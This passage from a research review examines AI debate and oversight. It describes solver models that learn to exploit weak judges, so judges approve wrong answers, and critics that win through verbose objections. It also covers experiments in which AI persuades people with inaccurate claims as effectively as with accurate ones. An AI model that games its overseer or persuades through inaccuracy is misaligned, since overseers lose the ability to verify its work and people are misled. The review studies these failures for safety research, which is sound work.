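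In the second paper, Google DeepMind researchers chose harder problems, similar to those in an American mathematics competition. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as the solver and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. The solver started slightly below that level and quickly passed it.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and reached 74.7% with one. It reached 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. More importantly, after the peak, the judge without a critic approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up.

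The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The solver learned to exploit this judge sooner than the normal one. When the solver could rebut the criticism, accuracy with the weakened judge rose almost to the level seen with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The extra round did not improve accuracy with the normal judge.

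In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train a critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suspect the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent.

The judge's task was also harder than in the theory of debate, where the judge only has to check a single step. Here the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Because flawed reasoning can still reach a right answer, a judge who had spotted a flaw might have to solve the problem to give a verdict.

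Debate worked in this experiment only after the researchers restricted the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrain them. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and a word limit would then probably hurt judges who lack the background most.

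### How persuasive current models are

People may also be swayed by sheer volume. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers prompted the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade with information.

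Compared with a neutral chat, AI moved people's ratings by about 14 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and ordinary people by 4.7. In a separate experiment on giving to charity, AI raised the average donation out of a £1 bonus by 21 pence, and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

AI seems to have outperformed the debaters because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (*r* = 0.05).

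Knowing more about the issue reduced AI's lead over human persuaders only a little, from 7.0 points to 5.4. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't measure how well knowledge protects people from being persuaded by AI.

We can't infer a judge's accuracy from these numbers. There is no answer key for whether a country should adopt a policy, so someone whose view moves 14 points hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A persuader can also support most policies with true facts, whereas a debater who defends a wrong answer in chemistry has to leave out or misstate something, which an informed opponent can point out. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard no opponent and weren't trying to find a correct answer.

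AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that wouldn't help a judge who has to give a verdict straight away. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This is the most relevant finding for judges, because a judge who lacks subject knowledge may have little to rely on except how accurate the claims seem.

### Whether a floor measured without training would hold

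Most evidence about human judges comes from persuaders not trained to win, some of which tended to avoid deception. The models in the New York code pilots defended wrong answers badly. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to follow an assigned line of reasoning, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

A stronger prompt doesn't solve this. When the DeepMind researchers told their solver to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed the instruction at first. With training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly. The researchers call prompted deception a relatively mild test and leave deception learned in training to future work.

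Of the studies that trained a model for approval, only Wen and colleagues' used human judges, and those judges faced a single model. The self-play experiment, Wells and colleagues' experiment and the DeepMind experiment all used language models as judges. None of these studies shows how well people would judge debaters trained to win.

The minimum expertise measured with an adviser not trained to persuade is therefore best treated as a lower limit on what judges need against one that was. A judge who can't catch the first adviser's errors will probably do no better against an adviser whose training favored errors people overlook, and even a judge who can catch them may fail against the second. The single-adviser results suggest this for both kinds of judge, although Chandna and colleagues' objection weakens the evidence from human judges.

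In debate, training could raise or lower the floor, because it improves the honest side as well. Training made the judge more accurate about hidden stories and kept it reliable in maths when the critic had a word limit, but made the judge less accurate in Wells and colleagues' experiment. The one explicit claim of a floor is in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, where Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal interpret their experiments with model judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* as showing that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a capability threshold. They did not train their debaters to win, so the threshold could be different after training.

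Researchers could measure the effect of training models to convince judges by showing people debates on the same questions from before and after the training, and checking whether those who knew least about the subject lost the most accuracy.
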